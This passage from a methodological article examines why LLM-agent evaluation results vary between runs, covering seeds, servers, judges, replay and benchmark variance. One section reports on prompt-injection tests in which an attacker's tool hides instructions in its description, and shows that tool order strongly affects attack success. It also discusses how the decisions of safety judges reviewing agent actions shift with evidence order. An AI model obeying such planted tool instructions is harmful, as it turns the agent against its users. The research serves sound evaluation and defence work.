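Bounite and Iklassov (2026), in *Attributing Security Outcomes in LLM-Agent Evaluations*, measured the consequences on Agent Security Bench, which tests whether agents follow planted instructions. In the setting they studied, each of 400 cases gives the agent two harmless tools and one attacker's tool with an instruction hidden in its description. The attack succeeds if the agent calls that tool and its output puts the attacker's goal in the transcript. They tested seven open-weight models at temperature zero, serving one request at a time, so the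 batch never changed.

With the same hash seed on the same running server, every model repeated all of its verdicts. With a new seed, Llama-3.1-8B changed 14.2% of its verdicts on average and 17.0% at most. Its attack success rate moved by no more than 5 points across five seeds, because most of the changes cancelled out. Gemma-3-27B changed 7.0% of its verdicts between two seeds and had a success rate of 8.2% under both.

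The seed affects the run through a single function, which turns the list of tool names into a set and back into a list, and this can change their order. In one case, the agent plays a psychological counsellor and the attacker's tool is DiagnosisManipulation. The attack failed with a seed that put this tool last and succeeded with one that put it first.

To check whether the seed affected the verdict only through tool order, Bounite and Iklassov made 20,770 comparisons, each between two runs of the same case with different seeds. The verdict changed in 1,313 comparisons, but in none of the 5,439 where both seeds produced the same tool order. In a second benchmark, InjecAgent, which lists its tools in a fixed order, a new seed changed none of 397 verdicts.

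Sorting the list would make the order repeatable but would also introduce a bias. The attackers' tools in this benchmark have names like DiagnosisManipulation, while the harmless tools have lower-case names with underscores. Standard sorting places capital letters first, so the attacker's tool always comes first in a sorted list and last in a reverse-sorted one. The table compares the effect of the seed with the effect of this choice of order.

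| Model | Verdicts changed by a new seed, on average | Range of attack success rate across seeds (points) | Attack success rate, sorted minus reverse-sorted (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 14.2% | 5.0 | +18.8 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 4.0% | 1.8 | +6.5 |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 5.1% | 2.5 | +6.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 2.3% | 1.5 | −2.0 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 2.5% | 1.5 | −0.8 |
| Qwen3-32B | 9.5% | 1.8 | +2.5 |
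| Gemma-3-27B | 6.0% | 2.5 | +1.8 |

For Llama-3.1-8B, 118 attacks succeeded when the tool list was reverse-sorted and 193 when it was sorted. 84 attacks succeeded only with the sorted list and 9 only with the reverse-sorted one, so the changes hardly cancelled out. Some models favour the first tool they read, which would explain why the effect is large for three of the seven models and small for the rest. Tool order also affects comparisons between models. Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-Nemo-12B were 0.4 points apart with reverse-sorted lists and 12.6 points apart with sorted ones.

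Bounite and Iklassov propose giving each case its own shuffled order, computed from a random key that the researcher records. With the key fixed, a new hash seed changed no verdict for any of the seven models. A new key still changes verdicts (13.6% on average for Llama-3.1-8B), but the researcher can repeat the test under several keys and average the results. Over twelve keys, the average success rate was 38.1%, between the 29.5% and 48.2% measured with the two sorted lists. They also propose statistical tests for comparing agents under such keys.

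If a real attacker can choose where the tool appears, the worst position matters more than the average over orders. The large effects come from one benchmark whose naming conventions happened to suit the attacker's tool. On AgentDojo, a similar benchmark, the seed changed what the agent saw in only 35 of 726 cases, and Llama-3.1-8B's outcome changed in 6 of those.

### Servers and model versions

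The exact repeats on Agent Security Bench came from one running copy of the model server. In the InjecAgent test, two copies with identical settings and the same hash seed produced different verdicts in 116 of 397 cases. One copy had just compiled its program for the GPU, and the other had loaded a compiled version from a cache. Bounite and Iklassov suspect that the two used different kernels and so rounded differently, but they did not confirm this. Moving to a second machine changed 4 of 400 verdicts for Llama-3.1-70B and 23 for Gemma-3-27B. A researcher who runs A before restarting the server and B afterwards may therefore mistake an effect of the restart for a difference between A and B. Repeating a few of A's runs on the new copy would help to reveal this.

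Users of hosted models can't choose which copy of the model they use. When Bounite and Iklassov repeated unchanged runs of two Google models through the public API, 13.8% of the verdicts changed for Gemini 3.8 Flash and 8.1% for Gemini 4 Argon. These noise floors for single verdicts are too high to separate the effect of the hash seed from ordinary variation. The paper specifies temperature zero only for the open-weight agents, so the hosted figures may include random sampling.

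The floor also depends on the task. On the 35 AgentDojo cases, no outcomes changed between identical runs for either Gemini model, while 10 changed for K2-Horizon-375B, served by its developer. The floor on one benchmark is therefore a poor guide to the floor on another, and measuring it requires repeating the actual tasks.

A provider may also replace the model behind a name without telling users. If A ran last month and B ran today, an update in between looks exactly like an effect of the prompt. It helps to save the dated model name and any fingerprint in the response, and to alternate runs of A and B so that an update affects both. Another method, Model Equality Testing, tests statistically whether new responses come from the same distribution as a saved set of old ones. It can detect a change, but it does not correct runs already collected.

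### Graders that are models

When a language model grades the runs, it can give the same trajectory different verdicts. Ma and colleagues measured this separately from the variation in the agent. They first ran two agents through the whole benchmark three times, with a fresh environment and simulated user each time. The success rate had a standard deviation of 1.21 points for GPT-5.4 and 0.70 for KIMI 2.6. They then kept one set of trajectories for each agent and reran only the judge, three times. The standard deviations were then 0.95 and 0.79 points, respectively.

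So the judge alone varied about as much as the whole process. We can't find the agent's share by subtracting one figure from the other, because every full repeat includes fresh judging and three repeats give only a rough standard deviation. For KIMI 2.6, the subtraction would give a negative variance. But the experiment shows that some apparent changes in an agent's behaviour come from the grader, and that regrading saved trajectories is an easy way to estimate how many.

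Replacing the judge had a much larger effect. Claude 4.5 Opus's success rate was 48.8% with Claude 4.5 Sonnet as the judge, 53.5% with Gemini 3.0 Flash and 58.5% with Qwen 3.5-397B. The ranking of agents was nearly the same under all three, although the Qwen judge scored Qwen agents noticeably more generously. The record should therefore include the grader's exact version. If that version changes partway through a comparison, a single version should regrade all the trajectories.

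A judge can also be sensitive to the order of its evidence. Bounite and Iklassov gave seven judge models 98 proposed tool calls, each with the relevant policy and conversation, and asked whether to allow the call, block it or ask the user. Rearranging the same evidence changed the decision on 7% of proposals for the most stable judge and on 17% to 91% for the other six. Repeating the evidence in the same order rarely changed the decision, so rerunning the judge would not have revealed the problem. These judges review actions before they happen, but a model that grades finished runs reads similar material and may have the same weakness.

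When a decision required agreement across three shuffled presentations, the share of proposals on which separate evaluations contradicted each other fell from 3–47% to at most 2%. But the judges then gave no decision on 5–65% of proposals, which someone else would have to review.

Simple graders can also go wrong, particularly when a run never really took place. Agent Security Bench counts an attack as failed whenever it does not succeed, even if the request never reached the model. In four runs, the server rejected all 400 requests because of their format, and the benchmark reported an attack success rate of 0% each time. The same fault can hide part of an effect. One defence appeared to leave Mistral-Nemo-12B's rate unchanged at about 30%, but the server had rejected up to 71 of the defended cases. Among the 320 cases that reached the model in every run, the defence raised the rate from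 30.3% to 35.6%. Adding a third verdict for runs that measured nothing avoids this, provided the researcher also reports how many there were.

### Recording and replaying tool results

Researchers can remove variation in the tools by recording one run and answering later calls from the record. *The Log is the Agent* (2026) describes a system that stores each tool result under the tool's name and a hash of its arguments, a short code computed from their text. When a later run makes the same call, the system returns the stored result without running the tool. It can also store each model response under a hash of the full request. A strict mode compares the new run with the record event by event and stops at the first difference.

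A tool call's name and arguments do not always identify the right result. If an agent lists a folder, deletes the backup and lists the folder again, the two listing calls are identical, but the second result should no longer include the backup. The method in *Repair or Resample?* (2026) therefore checks the call's position in the sequence as well. Its guarantee also requires the same code and starting state, a program that is deterministic between recorded events, and a record of everything that came from outside, including the order in which parallel parts of the system acted.

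Replaying the model's responses as well reproduces an old run exactly, which helps in studying an accident but doesn't show what the agent would do next time, because nothing calls the model. Chawla and Koul (2026), in *Chronicle*, replay chosen parts of a run and execute the rest live. They recorded six failures using simulated model responses, and a full replay gave the same result 20 times out of 20. They then deliberately broke the safeguards in the tools. Tests that ran the tools live caught every change that let the recorded unsafe action through, while tests that replayed everything caught none. To compare A and B, a researcher would do the reverse, replaying the tool results and running the model live.

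This works only until the agent makes a call that nobody recorded. Suppose the record comes from a run of A that listed the folder and deleted the backup. If B opens the README first, there is no stored answer to return. In Kamiński and colleagues' benchmark such a call produces an error, so an agent that finds an entirely new route to the goal fails the task. They accept this because it gives every model the same environment. In a comparison of two prompts, though, it could be seriously misleading, because a record made with A will contain more of the calls that A tends to make. B would then get more errors, which might change its behaviour.

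*Replayable Financial Agents* (2026) calls for an explicit rule for unmatched calls. Sending them to the live tool avoids the errors but lets live data back in. Where possible, a frozen copy of the environment is usually better, because it can answer calls that aren't in the record. For the backup task, this means a container that the harness resets after each run, so that every run starts with the same files and the same clock time. Nobody can copy a live search engine this way, so a researcher whose agent uses one may have to rely on the record and count the unmatched calls separately for A and B. If B has many more, the difference in their results may come from the replay.

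## How one changed token becomes a different course of action

Once two runs have produced different tokens, the model computes all its later scores from different text. For example, one run of the backup task might begin "I'll look for old files" and another "I'll look at the folder". The first may then search by date while the second lists everything. The tools return different results, which the agent uses to choose its next step. The runs can therefore keep differing even if there are no more rounding differences on the server.

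Chu and colleagues tested how much of the later difference between outputs comes from the few tokens that flip. They compared the output of an ordinary batched server with a reference output, and corrected the token and its cached values only where the two disagreed. They needed an average of 0.93 to 2.35 corrections per output, depending on the model, to reproduce the entire reference in all four models. The test covered only single answers without tools, but it shows that one or two tokens can account for every later difference in a text.

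### A simple model of the first divergence

Let q be the probability that two runs choose different next tokens while their contexts are still identical. If q is the same at every position, and what happens at one position is independent of the others, the probability that the runs agree over T tokens is

(1 − q)^T

The table shows the result for an illustrative q of 0.0001 (0.01%) and for the lowest and highest flip rates Chu and colleagues measured, about 0.3% and 1.3%.

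| q | Agree over 100 tokens | Agree over 1,000 tokens | Agree over 20,000 tokens | Median first divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 99% | 90% | 14% | about token 6,900 |
| 0.3% | 74% | 5% | about 0% | about token 230 |
| 1.3% | 27% | about 0% | about 0% | about token 53 |

Even a very small q makes two runs unlikely to match exactly over a long trajectory, and at the measured rates they are unlikely to match even over one long answer. The Feynman test by Thinking Machines produced 80 distinct completions, the most common of which appeared 78 times, so two runs picked at random would match between 1% and 8% of the time. Over 1,000 tokens, this implies a q of roughly 0.3% to 0.4%, which is similar to the measured rates.

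But q varies from position to position. All the completions in the Feynman test were identical for the first 102 tokens, which would be almost impossible if every position carried a risk of 0.3%. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) found a similar pattern in 1,000 responses to one prompt, all generated with the same random seed. When the responses were arranged as a tree that branches wherever they differ, about 95% of the points in the tree had only one continuation.

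The formula stays nearly accurate when q varies within a single output, because the result depends almost entirely on the average q. It can be far off when q varies between tasks. Suppose q is zero for half of the tasks and 0.02% for the other half, which keeps the average at 0.01%. Over 20,000 tokens, the runs would agree on about 51% of tasks, but the formula with the average q gives 14%.

Rounding shifts are also not independent from run to run. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty found exactly the same number of flips and the same spread of shifts with batches of 16, 32 and 64, which suggests that the kernels added the numbers in the same order each time. Two runs can agree at any length if their batches lead to the same order of addition. If the orders differ, the runs may split at the same near tie every time. Ten runs may therefore fall into two or three groups of identical trajectories.

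The formula also leaves out the tools. If a tool result contains a timestamp, two contexts can differ at that point whatever q is. The formula covers only the first divergence, so we can't use it to determine whether the runs went on to differ in any important way.

### Where agents first diverge

Bjarnason and colleagues ran their agents ten times on each of 500 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which agents try to fix reported problems in real software. The table covers two models run with a minimal harness called nano-agent. It shows the median point at which a pair of runs first diverged, counted from the end of the shared prompt and excluding pairs that never diverged.

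| Model | Default temperature | Median first divergence at the default | Median first divergence at temperature zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE-preview | 1.0 | token 5 | token 56 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.6 | token 9 | token 32 |

Setting the temperature to zero delayed the split by a few dozen tokens, but the runs still diverged within about the first 1% of the trajectory. A split this early usually comes in the model's opening remarks, before any tool has returned a result, so differences in tool results are unlikely to be the cause. Across the same 60,000 trajectories, benchmark scores also varied from one repetition to the next.

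In the simple model, medians of 56 and 32 correspond to q values of about 1.2% and 2.1%. These are near or above the top of the range that Chu and colleagues found, perhaps because the models and servers differ. Another possible reason is that an agent's first sentences contain unusually many near ties, since there are many equally good ways for it to say that it is about to start.

Bjarnason and colleagues expect longer trajectories to diverge more in substance as well, though they did not test this. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (Mehta, 2026) offers some support. Mehta ran four models ten times on each of 200 questions at a temperature of 0.7, and questions that took more steps also produced more distinct sequences of actions, with rank correlations of 0.50 to 0.74. However, the difficulty of the questions could explain both the extra steps and the greater variation. Length alone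 is also a poor guide to which of two models will vary more. On 50 coding tasks, Gemini 3 Pro averaged 82 steps and Llama 3.1 70B averaged 28, but Llama's step count varied more from run to run relative to its average.

### The Django Paginator case

In one example, Bjarnason and colleagues ran Qwen3-32B at temperature zero on a task from Django, a Python framework for building websites. The agent had to change Django's Paginator class, which divides a long list into pages, so that a program could loop over the pages directly. Two runs produced the same reasoning for 93 tokens.

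At token 94, one run continued with "Let me search for the Paginator class" and the other with "Let me check the Django source code". The first run then searched a single file, whose location the model had assumed, while the second searched the whole directory. The assumed location was correct, but the first run failed because it inserted the new method in the wrong place and broke the file's syntax. The second run examined more of the code, put the method in the right place and passed.

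One pair of runs isn't enough to conclude that the word "search" caused the failure, because both runs made many more choices after token 94, and either might have ended differently if repeated from that point. To find out, a researcher could restart the agent twenty times from each version of the text at token 94 and compare the success rates. If both versions succeeded about half of the time, the split at token 94 would have had little effect on the chance of success, even though the two runs first diverged there.

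The tokens that rounding can flip may not usually be the most important ones. *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (2024) looks for tokens at which the likely outcome of a text changes abruptly. A token's probability barely predicted whether it was one of these, and many of the strongest examples had a high probability. A token with a very high probability leads the alternatives by too wide a margin for rounding to change it. If agents behave similarly, rounding can't change many of the choices that determine the outcome, and many of the near ties are only between phrasings.

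### Splits that change little

Bjarnason and colleagues chose the Django case as an illustration, and many splits have no such consequences. Mehta also ran a smaller test at temperature zero, repeating each of 20 questions five times. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro averaged 1.0 distinct action sequences per question, GPT-5 averaged 1.4 and Llama 3.1 70B averaged 2.3. At a temperature of 0.7, Llama's average rose to 3.3, but its accuracy stayed at 82%. No model's accuracy changed by more than two points across the three temperatures he tried. His agents had only three tools and usually finished in about five steps, so they had fewer chances to go wrong than a coding agent. The GPT-5 figure may not be for temperature zero, because GPT-5 mini reportedly accepts only a temperature of 1 and the same may be true of GPT-5.

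Yagubyan ran six models ten times on each of 19 office tasks, such as finding a contact and scheduling a meeting, at a temperature of 1.0. The average similarity between runs was 0.87 for tool sequences and 0.69 for arguments. Fewer than 5% of the final messages matched exactly, and matches were rare even when the tool sequences were identical. When runs differed in their tool calls, the first difference came in the first two steps 60% of the time.

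Differences in tool sequence were associated with failure. Combinations of model and task with a tool-sequence similarity of at least 0.90 had a success rate of 90.2%, compared with 61.2% for the rest. Argument similarity had no clear relationship with success (r = 0.12), probably because many of the differences didn't affect the result, such as "Alice" versus "alice" in a search that ignores capitals. Arguments can still matter, as in the backup task, where the argument to the delete command determines which file is deleted.

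### Same patient, different orders

In *Same Patient, Different Order*, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) compared trajectories, actions and verdicts in the same runs. They used MedAgentBench, a benchmark in which an agent reads real, de-identified patient records through a simulated system and sends requests to record a measurement, order a test or medication, or refer the patient. They ran two small open-weight models, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B, five times on each of 50 tasks at each of two temperatures, for a total of 1,000 runs.

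The researchers used 0.05 as the lower temperature because greedy decoding repeated exactly on their local server, which handled one request at a time, so temperature zero would have given them no variation to measure. The software still samples at 0.05, so the results show how small differences spread, but the rates don't apply to temperature zero. When the researchers sent other requests to the server at the same time, 4 of 12 sets of 20 identical greedy calls stopped repeating exactly. In the one set whose answers they describe, the wording and part of the diagnosis changed, but the recommended action did not.

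In the table, "orders" includes every request to add something to the record. A task counts as different if any two of its five runs differed.

| Number of tasks | Qwen at 0.05 | Qwen at 0.7 | Llama at 0.05 | Llama at 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectory differed, out of all 50 | 28 | 49 | 35 | 50 |
| At least one run placed an order | 20 | 20 | 21 | 43 |
| Orders differed | 3 | 10 | 11 | 43 |
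| Orders differed and the verdict changed | 0 | 0 | 8 | 21 |
| Orders differed but the verdict stayed the same | 3 | 10 | 3 | 22 |

Many trajectories differed even when the orders were the same, especially for Qwen. But runs with the same verdict could still take different actions. For Llama at 0.7, the benchmark gave all five runs the same verdict on 22 of the 43 tasks where the orders differed. For Qwen, it did so on every task where the orders differed.

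Some of the differences in orders were substantial. On 26 tasks, Llama at temperature 0.7 placed an order in some runs and none in others. On 28 tasks, the content of its order, such as a dose or a recorded value, changed between runs. In one task, the agent had to record a blood pressure of 118/77. It entered "118/77" under the code for systolic pressure in one run, 118 under the code for diastolic pressure in another, and 77 under the diastolic code in a third.

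A difference that looks trivial can also matter. Some runs sent an order to the correct address on the record server, and others sent it to a more general one. The benchmark never carries out these requests and reports success for any readable request. When Bellibatlu and colleagues sent the same order to both addresses on the real server software, the server created the order at the correct address and rejected it at the more general one. By contrast, "Orthopaedic surgical referral" and "Orthopedic surgery referral" are labels for the same procedure code, which determines what the agent has ordered. Counting such label differences as differences in content would have raised the number of tasks with different content from 0 to 10 for Llama at 0.05.

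Across both models and temperatures, 38 cases had a stable verdict, and in 36 of them all five runs failed. In the other two, all five runs passed and only the label differed. The failing runs went wrong in different ways but received the same score, and no agent in the experiment passed every time while changing what it ordered. A stronger model might vary less, or might vary among several correct solutions.

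### Matching the measure to the claim

To show that two runs or two configurations behave alike, a researcher has to decide which differences count. The table lists several claims about the backup task, with a suitable comparison for each and a difference that the comparison would miss.

| Claim | What to compare | A difference it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| The agent follows the same procedure | Exact sequence of tool names | Deleting a different file |
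| The agent takes the same kinds of action | Set of actions, in any order | Asking after deleting instead of before |
| The agent acts on the same files | Arguments of corresponding calls | An extra call with no counterpart |
| The folder ends up the same | Final state of the files | Deleting with or without permission |

Suppose one run lists the folder, asks the user and then deletes the backup, while another lists the folder, deletes the backup and then asks. Each sequence has three steps, and turning one into the other takes two edits, so the sequence similarity is 1 − 2/3, or about 0.33. A measure that compares only how often each action occurs would give a perfect score of 1, even though the second run asks too late for the user to prevent the deletion.

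In other tasks, the order of actions does not matter. *Recursive Semantic Divergence for LLM Agent Consistency* (2026) gives the example of two runs that book a hotel and a flight in opposite orders and both end with a confirmed trip. A step-by-step comparison marks the first two actions as contradictions, even though the final responses agree.

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on web research and customer service tasks, with five runs per task. The temperature was zero except for reasoning models, which ran at their default settings. The agents were considerably more consistent in how often they used each type of action than in the order of those actions. A study that reports only sequence similarity could therefore make an agent look erratic when it mostly does the same things in a different order.

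Comparing arguments step by step also mismatches calls when one run makes an extra call at the beginning. Every later call moves down one place, so, for example, a list command is compared with a read command, then a read command with a delete command. Yagubyan's measure of arguments works this way, which he lists as a limitation. It is better to match corresponding calls first and count the unmatched ones separately.

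For a claim about one specific behaviour, such as deleting backups without asking, comparing verdicts may be enough without these general measures.

### Comparing studies with different numbers of runs

Bellibatlu and colleagues' main measure asks whether a task's runs ever differed. That number can only rise as a researcher adds runs, because a new run may disagree with the earlier ones but can't remove a disagreement that already exists. Suppose an agent deletes the backup in 10% of runs and the runs are independent. The probability that n runs include both a deletion and a non-deletion is

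1 − 0.1ⁿ − 0.9ⁿ

This is 27% with three runs, 41% with five and 65% with ten, so the same agent would look more than twice as inconsistent in a study with ten runs as in a study with three. The number of distinct action sequences, which Mehta reports, also tends to grow with the number of runs.

Pairwise disagreement, the share of all pairs of runs of a task that differ, avoids this. In the example, two runs differ if one deletes and the other doesn't, so the probability is 2 × 0.1 × 0.9, or 18%. More runs make the estimate more precise without changing its expected value. For Llama at 0.7, the orders differed at least once on 100% of the tasks with orders, but only 78% of pairs disagreed. For Qwen at 0.05, the figures were 15% and 8%.

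Some scores depend on the number of runs even though their formulas don't include it. Rabanser and colleagues measure the consistency of verdicts as (2p̂ − 1)², where p̂ is the share of a task's runs that succeed. An agent that succeeds exactly half of the time should score 0, but p̂ is rarely exactly one half, so the expected score with K independent runs is 1/K, or 0.20 with five runs and 0.10 with ten. This doesn't affect their comparisons between models, because every model had five runs, but their scores can't be compared directly with those from a study that used ten.

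Comparing pairwise disagreement across studies still requires them to average over similar tasks. Bellibatlu and colleagues include only tasks on which at least one run placed an order, so adding runs can bring in tasks where orders are rare. The pairs also overlap. Five runs make ten pairs, but each run appears in four of them, so treating the pairs as ten independent observations overstates the precision of the result.

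## How much outcomes vary when nothing is changed

When researchers repeat a coding benchmark without changing the configuration, the score usually moves by a point or two. But even at temperature zero, 10% to 20% of the individual tasks commonly switch between pass and fail between runs.

### Ten repeats of SWE-bench Verified

Bjarnason and colleagues made the largest measurement, with 60,000 trajectories. They combined three models, two harnesses and two temperatures into 12 configurations, and ran each configuration ten times on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. The harnesses were nano-agent and R2E-Gym, which has more features. The third model was Devstral-2, a large open-weight coding model that they called through its developer's API.

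The table gives the average percentage of tasks solved, followed by the run-to-run standard deviation, which measures how much the score varies when the same configuration repeats the same tasks.

| Model and harness | Default temperature | Score at the default | Score at temperature zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, nano-agent | 0.6 | 16.4 ± 0.7 | 16.4 ± 1.2 |
| Qwen3-32B, R2E-Gym | 0.6 | 23.9 ± 1.4 | 22.3 ± 1.8 |
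| DeepSWE-preview, nano-agent | 1.0 | 31.4 ± 1.0 | 20.4 ± 1.0 |
| DeepSWE-preview, R2E-Gym | 1.0 | 34.4 ± 1.5 | 19.2 ± 1.5 |
| Devstral-2, nano-agent | 0.2 | 63.5 ± 1.1 | 63.8 ± 1.6 |
| Devstral-2, R2E-Gym | 0.2 | 34.9 ± 1.5 | 35.4 ± 1.7 |

Across the ten runs of each configuration, the best and worst scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. For example, Qwen3-32B on R2E-Gym at temperature zero scored 19.8% in its worst run and 25.2% in its best.

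The range also grows with the number of runs. If scores follow a normal distribution, ten runs span about 3.1 standard deviations on average and three runs about 1.7, so the standard deviation is better for comparing studies. With a standard deviation of 1.5 points, which is typical here, two single runs of the same configuration differ by 2 points or more about a third of the time. Papers often report improvements of that size. Bjarnason and colleagues cite another group's work on coding agents, which found a median standard deviation of 1.2 points on the same benchmark, so at least two groups have measured variation of about this size.

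### Whether temperature zero reduces the spread

In the table, the standard deviation at temperature zero is larger than at the default temperature in four of the six rows and equal in the other two, which Bjarnason and colleagues call counter-intuitive. But ten runs give only a rough estimate of a standard deviation. The 95% confidence interval extends from about 0.7 to 1.8 times the estimate, so the 1.2 for Qwen3-32B on nano-agent could be anywhere from 0.8 to 2.2, and the 0.7 it is compared with could be as high as 1.3.

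That row shows the largest increase of the six, and a ratio at least that far from 1 in either direction would arise by chance about one time in eight. Averaging the six ratios on a logarithmic scale gives 1.24, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.9 to 1.6. This doesn't establish that temperature zero increases the spread, but it makes it unlikely that temperature zero reduces the spread by much more than a tenth on average across these six setups. People who choose temperature zero to get steadier scores presumably hope for a larger reduction. These calculations assume roughly normal scores. The researchers tested that assumption and rejected it for only one of the 12 configurations, although ten runs are too few to detect a modest departure from normality.

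Temperature has a clearer effect in other experiments. Bellibatlu and colleagues tested two models on medical records, and both models' trajectories, orders and verdicts varied significantly more at the higher of the two temperatures. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) measured how often language models that grade answers change their decisions. Lowering the temperature from 1.0 to zero cut the rate from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini.

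A likely reason for the contrast is when the runs split. A judge that writes a short answer at temperature zero can often finish before any near tie between tokens flips. The SWE-bench agents split after a few dozen tokens, with nearly the whole trajectory still to come.

Temperature zero had a much larger effect on one model's average. DeepSWE-preview fell from 31.4% to 20.4% on nano-agent and from 34.4% to 19.2% on R2E-Gym. With ten runs at each temperature, the standard error of the 11-point drop on nano-agent is about 0.45 points, so chance cannot explain it. The other two models barely changed. Their largest difference, 1.6 points for Qwen3-32B on R2E-Gym, is about 2.2 standard errors, which is not very surprising for the largest of four differences.

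Bjarnason and colleagues conclude that random exploration helps DeepSWE-preview solve problems. Greedy decoding may also do specific damage, for instance by trapping the model in repeated text, and their experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations. Either way, setting the temperature to zero changes the agent being tested. A researcher who evaluates this model at zero, when people use it at 1.0, gets a score about a third lower with hardly any less noise.

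### Why a steady total can hide unsteady tasks

A benchmark score can be fairly stable while many of the verdicts behind it change, because gains on some tasks offset losses on others. Suppose that task i passes with probability pᵢ. Its verdict, counted as 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, has a variance of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ). If the N tasks vary independently of each other, the variances add up, and the score, which is the average verdict, has the variance

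Var(score) = (1/N²) · Σᵢ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) = v / N

where v is the average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) over the tasks. Two runs disagree on task i with probability 2pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), so the expected share of tasks on which they disagree is 2v, or

D = 2N · Var(score)

For a standard deviation of 1.5 points on 500 tasks, D = 2 × 500 × 0.015² = 0.225, so two runs of the same configuration would disagree on about 22% of the tasks, or about 112. If each disagreement is equally likely to be a gain or a loss, most of them cancel, and the net difference has a standard deviation of √112, or about 10.6 tasks, which is 2.1 points.

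The same formula gives 5% for a standard deviation of 0.7 points, 10% for 1.0 and 32% for 1.8. These figures are rough because D depends on the square of the standard deviation, which magnifies the uncertainty from having only ten runs. For an estimate of 1.5 points, the interval for D extends from about 11% to 50%, the highest possible value.

The formula also assumes that task outcomes vary independently. If a slow server causes timeouts on many tasks in the same run, the score will vary more than it would if the tasks were independent, and the formula will overstate D. Where a study reports the changed verdicts, it is better to count them directly.

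### Counting the changed verdicts

*ReFold* (Su, Tian and colleagues, 2026) tests seven configurations, each run twice on the same 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. Every run used temperature zero and a freshly restarted server. The configurations differ in how they keep the agent's history within a limit. Some have a model summarise the history, one moves old tool results to a store from which the agent can retrieve them, and one replaces old results with placeholders. The paper's own method, also called ReFold, replaces repeated text and finished steps with short notes.

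| History and limit | Solved in run 1 | Solved in run 2 | Lost | Gained | Changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, 16k tokens | 38 | 35 | 5 | 2 | 7 |
| Retrievable store, 16k | 27 | 24 | 7 | 4 | 11 |
| Placeholders, 16k | 17 | 25 | 5 | 13 | 18 |
| Summaries, 64k | 38 | 37 | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Summaries and ReFold, 64k | 37 | 39 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Full history, 256k | 37 | 39 | 3 | 5 | 8 |
| ReFold, 256k | 39 | 37 | 5 | 3 | 8 |

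Between 5 and 18 of the 50 verdicts (10% to 36%) changed in each pair. Across all seven pairs, 18% changed, close to what the formula implies for the larger study.

From these pairs, Su and colleagues conclude that a difference of up to four tasks between two configurations is within run-to-run noise. We can test this rule by treating each changed verdict as a coin flip between gain and loss. With 8 changed tasks, the net difference has a standard deviation of √8, or about 2.8 tasks, and exceeds four in 7% of cases, so the threshold is reasonable for the steadier configurations. With 11 changed tasks, as in the retrievable-store configuration, the net difference would exceed four 23% of the time even though nothing had changed.

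The configuration with placeholders went from 17 solved tasks to 25, but when 18 tasks change, a net difference of eight or more happens by chance about 10% of the time. The noise depends on how many tasks change, so one threshold can't serve every configuration. A difference below the threshold also doesn't rule out a real effect. Four tasks out of 50 are 8 percentage points, and a real effect of that size could easily be mistaken for noise.

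The placeholder configuration is plausibly unstable because the agent works so close to the limit on request length that a few extra lines of output can determine whether it finishes. In the run with 17 solved tasks, the agent sent the model a request over that limit on 26 of the 50 tasks.

Two other papers counted changes at temperature zero on different tasks. *REFLEX with Jev for Efficient Selective Control in LLM Agents* (2026) reports a baseline agent that solved 88 of 100 tasks in one run and 91 in another. The two runs differed only in a table of prices and in settings for a component that the baseline doesn't use. In the second run, the agent failed six tasks it had solved in the first and solved nine of the twelve it had failed. A developer who studied the twelve failures to find out what the agent can't do would have been misled about most of them.

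*WatchPoint* (2026) compares a coding agent that builds web applications alone with the same agent helped by a simulated user. The simulated user steps in only after the first attempt has failed, so the first attempts in both conditions are repeated runs of the same configuration. The verdicts on those attempts differed in 113 of 980 cases (11.5%) for one coding model and 104 of 820 (12.7%) for another. Scores on individual projects, which had only about 20 tasks each, varied much more than the totals. One project's score fell from 60% to 25%, which would have looked like an effect of the simulated user if that project had been the only one in the experiment.

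### Where repeated runs agree more

Some language-model systems give much steadier results. In *MemCode*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested a memory system for agents on LoCoMo, a set of 1,540 questions about long conversations. They repeated the test six times with GPT-4o-mini at temperature zero. The scores ranged from 77.86% to 78.70%, a difference of 13 questions, with a standard deviation of 0.35 points.

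The total score is this steady partly because there are many questions. With the same share of unstable questions, a set of 500 would have a standard deviation of about 0.6 points. But the individual questions are also more stable. The formula implies that two runs disagree on about 4% of them, or about 7% if we apply it to the four question categories separately and combine the results. Scores within a category can still vary when the total is steady. The smallest category, with 96 questions, ranged from 43.75% to 50.00% over the same six runs.

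*Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) tested judge models at temperature zero, with the model version fixed. The judges compared each pair of answers from two benchmarks ten times. Two repeats of the same comparison disagreed 4.94% of the time on one benchmark and 5.29% on the other. The table compares these results with those for agents.

| Work at temperature zero | Items | Verdicts that differ between two runs |
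|---|---|---|
| Repairing software, ten runs | 500 | 10–32% (calculated from the spread) |
| Repairing software, pairs of runs | 50 | 10–36% |
| Mixed configurations of one agent baseline | 100 | 15% |
| Building web applications | 980 and 820 | 11.5% and 12.7% |
| Answering questions from memory | 1,540 | 4–7% (calculated from the spread) |
| Judging pairs of answers | 5,000 and 8,050 | 4.9% and 5.3% |

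Length probably explains some of the difference. Once the system has retrieved the relevant memories, it answers a LoCoMo question with a single model call, and its answers average about 73 words, while a SWE-bench agent makes dozens of calls. But length can't explain all of it, because the baseline agent that had 15% of its verdicts change averaged only about four calls to its main model per task.

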